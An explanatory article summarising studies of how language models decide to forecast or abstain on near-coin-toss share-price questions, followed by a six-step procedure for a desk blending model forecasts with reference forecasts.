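A forecasting desk usually gives a model prices, polls or news along with the question, and this information can change whether the model answers. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, a question close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators.

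The extra commitment depended little on whether the panel's figures were real. In a second experiment, the models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real figures and 36.8% with a full panel of invented figures. The short panel still contained a price and some indicators, so the experiment compares a full panel with a shorter one, not with no panel.

In the first experiment, the average distance of stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 points with no data to 7.7 with the full panel, so a desk that monitored only the forecasts would have missed most of the change in behaviour. Most forecasts were cautious, and only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. A forecast of 53% on a coin toss does little harm by itself, but the forecasts still had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 from always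 answering 50%.

Three Claude models account for nearly all of the effect of invented panels. They committed in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four models never committed in that experiment, though one of them mostly gave unreadable replies. Another three almost always committed. This is a reason to test the particular model in use, since changing the layout of its data could affect how often it abstains.

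Prompting the models to judge whether the outcome was predictable before acting cut commitment on the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. The predictability prompt could help a desk that has no reference forecast. A desk that has one should get a forecast from the model every time and decide for itself whether to use it, because questions the model can't predict may be just as hard for the market.

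### A procedure for a desk

1. **From the first question, keep complete records.** The desk should collect the model's forecast before showing it the reference, and save both along with the source, the date, the market price, the time remaining and the stated confidence. The order matters because showing models the reference first halved their combination value in the test by Tiwari and colleagues, though the loss may differ for models that can search.

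2. **With little or no resolved history, publish the reference forecast.** The competence gate does this until 150 outcomes are available, but nobody has shown that 150 is the best number. In one of Moon's experiments on factual questions, an external threshold fitted on 100 labelled questions did worse than never answering, and one fitted on 200 did better. If there is no reference, the desk can withhold forecasts near 50%, but this relies on calibration that it hasn't yet been able to check.

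3. **After about 150 outcomes, start blending.** The desk fits one weight for all sources and moves gradually to separate weights as each source builds up a history. This is the best-tested step. It lowered the loss by 3.35% in the main study, though the later check was inconclusive.

4. **With a long history from one source, decide whether the model is worth running there.** If the gain stays close to zero, as it did over 1,904 Polymarket questions, the desk can stop using the model on that source and lose little. This follows from the measured gains, but no study has run it as a policy.

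5. **With ample history overall, let the weight depend on more than the source.** The desk can add the time remaining, the market price and the stated confidence one at a time, and keep each only if it improves forecasts on later questions. More elaborate methods did no better than the gate in the competence study, but its models could not search, and no published test has added stated confidence.

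6. **After a change of model, prompt or type of question, check the weights again before relying on them.** Moon's threshold failed when the questions changed, and Aggarwal's models changed their behaviour when the data panel did. Neither experiment used blended forecasts, so how quickly a desk's weights go out of date is still unknown.
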